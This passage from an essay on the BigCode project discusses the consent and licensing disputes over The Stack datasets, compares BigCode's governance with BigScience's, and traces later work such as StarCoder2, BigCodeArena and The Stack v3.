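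In the *Opt-out form* discussion, a user posting as clem defended the project on Hugging Face's behalf. He called The Stack "a great practical middle ground", big enough to train good models and more open than the usual practice of secretly collecting code. He also offered to help anyone who would lead work on an opt-in dataset. His critic called this a false choice, because BigCode could have asked for permission. The Stack did give developers more control than companies that disclose nothing, but that is not the same as having their consent.

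The argument from licences became much weaker with The Stack v2, which includes files with no licence at all. Code without a licence defaults to "all rights reserved", as *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) points out, so its author has not invited anyone to reuse it. Most of the repositories ServiceNow had originally collected had no licence, so the change made a very large amount of code available. The opt-out was the only protection left for the developers who had written it.

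BigCode still excluded copyleft code from v2, partly because it was unsure how the community felt about training on it. Oddly, this meant that developers who had permitted reuse under a copyleft licence were better protected from inclusion than those who had given no permission. That protection was incomplete, however, as *Cracks in The Stack* traced hundreds of thousands of files in the dataset to projects with restrictive licences. When someone copies such a file into a repository without its licence, an automated check can easily mistake it for unlicensed code.

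In a second complaint, also titled *Legal issue(s)*, the complainant argues that an opt-out is no defence against copyright infringement. Whether training on such code infringes copyright at all is a separate question. One NixOS commenter cited *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which a US court found the use of copyrighted works to train language models "quintessentially transformative", which favours fair use. That reasoning about training does not automatically cover distributing copies of the files in a public dataset.

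Hugging Face kept the same policy in 2026 with *The Stack v3*. Both parts include files with no detected licence, and developers who object must still find their own code and ask for its removal.

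## How BigCode compared with BigScience, and what became of it

BigCode took its basic form from BigScience, and several people worked on both. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, of BigCode's core team, had co-chaired BigScience's group on law and ethics, and Yacine Jernite had led its work on data. Christopher Akiki, the Leipzig researcher who contributed to five areas of SantaCoder, is the first author of *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), a case study of the earlier project. Harm de Vries took the idea for BigCode to Thomas Wolf, who had helped to start BigScience.

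### How BigScience worked

BigScience grew out of an offer of computing power. In late 2020 and early 2021, Wolf talked with two French public bodies, GENCI and IDRIS, about what AI researchers could do with Jean Zay, a public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics processors. They chose a language model of about 100 billion parameters, because private companies were training such models without oversight from the wider research community. GENCI then granted the computing time. According to *BLOOM* (2022), the founding members were Hugging Face and French researchers in language technology, but the project soon opened to others and over 1,200 people registered.

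BigScience's guide to its working groups has 13 headings. Three of them (data, modelling and evaluation) are each divided into five smaller groups. Others covered specialised subjects such as the project's carbon footprint, biomedical text and mathematical theorem proving. Akiki and colleagues count 10 groups at the start and 30 by the end.

Everyone who joined became an "advisor", which meant reading a newsletter every two weeks and giving feedback. To do more, people added their names to a group's list in a shared document. Because signing up was so easy, the lists don't reliably show who did the work, and the legal group's list includes one name twice.

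Each group had at least one chair, who coordinated the work, organised decisions, wrote regular summaries and enforced the code of conduct. If nobody else in the group was active, the chairs had to do the minimum work themselves. For a data group, that could mean gathering text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This was sensible because other groups couldn't train a model without data.

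Chairs put themselves forward, and existing chairs had a say in adding new ones. The group that organised the workshop voted when it had to choose between candidates. But the organisers, "Thomas Wolf in particular", could also turn candidates away or ask chairs to step down if they were not putting in enough work. They warned candidates to expect "a certain degree of arbitrariness" and apologised for it in advance.

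The groups were supposed to decide by consensus, addressing the concerns of everyone who was directly affected by a decision or had relevant expertise before moving on. All the chairs held a call every two weeks to keep the groups in touch. The organisers put the final version of the project's ethical charter to members in a questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but reached people who had no time for long debates about ethics.

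### What BigCode kept and changed

| | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A multilingual model, with wide research on data, law and social impact | A code LLM to match Codex |
| Groups | 10 working groups, later 30 | 5 named working groups, plus task forces |
| Who could join | Researchers, and people with expertise relevant to the social aspects | Researchers, with other experts by invitation |
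| Leadership | Chairs in each group, Hugging Face over the whole | A steering committee with one leader from each host company |
| Computing power | Public supercomputer | The host companies' own clusters |
| Staff | 12 to 45 people working full-time | Equivalent of 6 full-time employees |
| Length | Planned as one year, took about 18 months | About seven months to StarCoder, then further releases |
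| Main results | ROOTS (a 1.6-terabyte dataset), BLOOM (176 billion parameters) and at least 16 other papers | The Stack, SantaCoder and StarCoder (15.5 billion parameters) |

Like BigScience, BigCode let any member join any group and did legal and ethical work alongside the technical work. It also adopted the idea of a model licence with use restrictions, which BigScience had developed for BLOOM.

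BigCode's biggest change from BigScience was its narrower goal. Akiki and colleagues acknowledge that BigScience could have trained a multilingual model with far fewer people if that had been its only aim. It would have needed only some of the modelling groups, the engineers and enough work to filter an existing collection of text. But BigScience also wanted scholars from different fields to work together, and it welcomed research that never fed into the model. Its groups on biomedical data and historical text eventually became separate projects.

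BigCode's focus probably helped it to finish in less than half the time, although StarCoder also had less than a tenth of BLOOM's parameters.

BigScience also had trouble doing its work in the right order. Ideally, its members would have settled rules for governing the data before looking for sources, and found the sources before preparing the text. The time limit on Jean Zay forced them to do much of this at the same time. BigCode largely avoided the problem because ServiceNow had collected the code before the launch and the host companies controlled their own clusters.

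But this left the volunteers with less influence. BigScience's organisers had approached outside groups, such as libraries and grassroots organisations, while still defining the project's goals, whereas BigCode's host companies had agreed on their goals before they invited anyone.

BigCode's entry rules were looser than BigScience's for researchers and tighter for other experts. BigScience expected researchers to belong to a research organisation and to publish papers as part of their job, while BigCode expected an affiliation only "in general". A software-licence lawyer could join BigCode only by invitation but could have applied directly to BigScience, which welcomed professional expertise on social questions. A skilled hobbyist would have had trouble joining either project. BigScience offered no mentoring and told people who wanted to learn about AI to sign up for its public events instead.

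BigCode also built a complete small model, SantaCoder, before the large one. BigScience's modelling groups had run small-scale experiments before the final training too, but with SantaCoder, BigCode also rehearsed later steps such as licensing and release.

The two projects also differed in their legal basis. BigScience considered setting up a legal entity, which could have raised money and hired staff, but this would have taken too long. Staying informal let people from industry take part without much oversight from their employers, but some companies with strict legal departments found it harder to join, and BigScience had no way to pay contributors. BigCode was based on a contract between its two host companies, though its volunteers still joined as individuals and were also unpaid.

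### Who had the final say in BigScience

Hugging Face kept a great deal of control over BigScience, although the project's emphasis on consensus makes it sound much less company-led than BigCode. Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people from BigScience and 13 other projects but none from BigCode, report that Hugging Face's chief scientific officer, the post Wolf held, had final authority over decisions. Only Hugging Face dealt with the administrators of the publicly funded supercomputer, so the company controlled the project's access to it.

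Hugging Face also supplied most of the steady labour. If at least 12 people worked full-time for a year, they put in at least 144 person-months, more than three times the 43 or so that BigCode's host companies contributed up to StarCoder. Akiki and colleagues write that Hugging Face often stepped in when consensus was too slow to meet a deadline, and they doubt BigScience would have achieved as much without this help.

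BigCode's steering committee was less of a departure from BigScience, where a company already made the final decisions, than it seems. BigCode put this arrangement in writing and divided the power between two companies, Hugging Face and ServiceNow.

Linåker and colleagues also quote an EleutherAI developer who thought BigScience's way of deciding took too much time and work: "Committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus." This is one person's impression, and only of BigScience. It applies poorly to BigCode's steering committee, a small body meant to step in only when wider discussion had failed, and if anything it supports having such a body.

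Two of the study's four authors had ties to the organisations involved. Ben Burtenshaw works at Hugging Face, and Jennifer Ding co-wrote BigCode's Governance Card. These ties give little reason to doubt the findings on BigScience, because an author who wanted to flatter Hugging Face would be unlikely to emphasise how much power it kept.

The participants' own views are harder to establish, because only 24 people, or about 2% of those registered, answered BigScience's survey at the end of the project. They rated communication within their groups very highly and communication between groups much lower. People who joined late had trouble finding their way among so many groups and channels. When asked what to do differently, most wanted a bit more steering, the chance to join earlier and more funding. Almost 70% said they would take part in a follow-up project. The respondents were probably among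 the keenest members, so the average volunteer may have been less satisfied.

BigCode had fewer groups and clearer leadership, which fit these wishes well. Wolf and Jernite helped write the case study, so BigCode's organisers may have had the complaints in mind, but there is no direct evidence that they designed the project in response to them.

As in BigCode, many of the people who signed up for BigScience made no visible contribution. Akiki and colleagues could link 365 people, about three in ten of those registered, to the project's released work. The StarCoder paper lists only about one in nine BigCode members as authors, but authorship is a stricter test of contribution.

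SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation that builds language models, has a much wider gap, with about 100 active members on its chat server and over 3,500 passive ones. Its founders make the critical decisions about training, while the community runs other initiatives, such as educational versions of the models.

Marin, a newer project that Linåker and colleagues discuss but did not include in their sample, is more open about the research itself. It calls itself an "open lab" and makes the whole process public from the first day. Contributors propose changes on GitHub, where others review them, as in ordinary open-source software. BigScience was less open than Marin but let anyone read its working documents by default. BigCode kept its discussions on a closed Slack workspace.

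### StarCoder2 and a third partner

BigCode released StarCoder2 in February 2024, in three sizes. According to ServiceNow's press release, ServiceNow trained the smallest model, Hugging Face the middle one and Nvidia, the chipmaker, the largest. A common rule of thumb gives the amount of computation each model needed:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

| Model | Trained by | Tokens | Operations | Share of total |
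|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | ServiceNow | 3.3 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 10% |
| StarCoder2-7B | Hugging Face | 3.7 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 26% |
| StarCoder2-15B | Nvidia | 4.3 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 64% |

Nvidia therefore did nearly two thirds of the computing, but the project's leadership did not change. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* lists Nvidia employees among its authors but names only ServiceNow and Hugging Face as the project's stewards, and its corresponding authors are still de Vries and Leandro von Werra. The new partnership made BigCode less dependent on any one cluster, since a company that dropped out would have taken only one model with it. But BigCode now relied on Nvidia, which had no formal part in leading the project, for the successor to its main model.

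BigCode also used a new source of data for the second version of The Stack, the archive of Software Heritage, a non-profit organisation that preserves source code. ServiceNow had downloaded the data for the first version itself. Volunteers did much the same work as before. Fifteen members looked through samples from around 1,000 file extensions, up from 300 in the first round, and BigCode excluded 130 of the extensions. This kind of task evidently still suited volunteers when the project grew.

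StarCoder was the best open code model at its release, according to its developers, but StarCoder2 faced much stronger competition. StarCoder2-15B beat other models of its size and matched or outperformed Meta's CodeLlama-34B, which was more than twice as large. But DeepSeekCoder-33B, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was better at completing code in widely used languages. Among the mid-sized models, StarCoder2-7B solved 35.4% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 47.6% for DeepSeekCoder-6.7B. BigCode's researchers could not explain why their 7B model did relatively badly.

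BigCode was still more open than these rivals, whose developers released the weights but did not disclose the training data. Researchers studying how data affects a code LLM had good reason to prefer StarCoder2, though programmers who just wanted the best free assistant might well have chosen DeepSeek.

Newer models soon overtook StarCoder2, as happens to most models. Epoch AI's *StarCoder 2 15B* ranks it 222nd of 248 models on a general index of capabilities as of mid-2026, down from 16th of 38 at its release. The index is a rough guide because it also covers subjects such as school mathematics and science, which were not the model's main purpose.

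### Later work under the BigCode name

BigCodeArena is a website where people compare code written by AI models. A user makes a request, two anonymous models answer, and the site runs both programs so the user can try them before voting for the better one. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports 14,123 conversations over five months, from more than 500 internet addresses. The team also recruited 15 volunteer experts because collecting votes from the public was slow. After removing short conversations and those in which nobody ran the code, it had 4,731 usable votes.

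The project's first author, Terry Yue Zhuo, works at Monash University and CSIRO's Data61, an Australian research institute, and had been an outside author on StarCoder2. All but two of the 40 authors come from outside the host companies, the exceptions being von Werra of Hugging Face and Torsten Scholak of ServiceNow Research. By comparison, 12 of SantaCoder's 41 authors had worked for the host companies.

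An outsider could therefore go on to lead a large project under the BigCode name. Evaluation suited this because Zhuo and colleagues were comparing existing models and did not need a cluster to train a new one. Linåker and colleagues found that evaluation is generally easier to open to contributors than model training, which requires scarce hardware and expertise. Zhuo's team intends BigCodeArena to be a long-term project.

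Anton Lozhkov, first author on the StarCoder2 paper, and colleagues at Hugging Face released The Stack v3 in July 2026, under the name HuggingFaceCode rather than BigCode. The main training set contains 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article about the release, the team credited BigCode's groundwork on filters, detecting personal information and governing the dataset.

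The team relied heavily on BigCode's work. It used the StarCoder2 filters and the StarPII detector, and it kept BigCode's "Am I in The Stack?" tool for developers who want to opt out. It also found that a bug had made BigCode discard more files from v2 than intended. A company team could thus use BigCode's tools and methods to carry on the work without the collaboration. Developers benefited from a dataset about two years newer, but BigCode's members had no formal role in deciding what went into it.

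On 3 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000 (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, calculates that this is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue. Huang gave no date for completing the purchase, and it is unclear whether the deal has closed.

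If the deal goes through, Nvidia will own one of BigCode's two host companies and the platform that stores BigCode's models, datasets and opt-out tool. Huang promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. He did not mention BigCode, so his promise covers access to its past work more clearly than any future collaboration.

BigCode still had a public presence in 2026. In December 2025 Hugging Face was hosting its evaluation tools and the opt-out checker. In June 2026 BigCode's page there listed recent papers by its members, and the latest article on the page was the October 2025 announcement of BigCodeArena. The papers show that members were doing research, but not that they were working together on BigCode.

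It is unclear whether the working groups still meet. Their discussions were never public, so a lack of news is weak evidence that they have stopped. The page lists both de Vries and von Werra as members, but that does not mean either still leads the project. Von Werra was at Hugging Face when the BigCodeArena paper came out. De Vries did not co-author it. He was at ServiceNow Research when BigCode released StarCoder2 in February 2024, but it is unclear where he works now.
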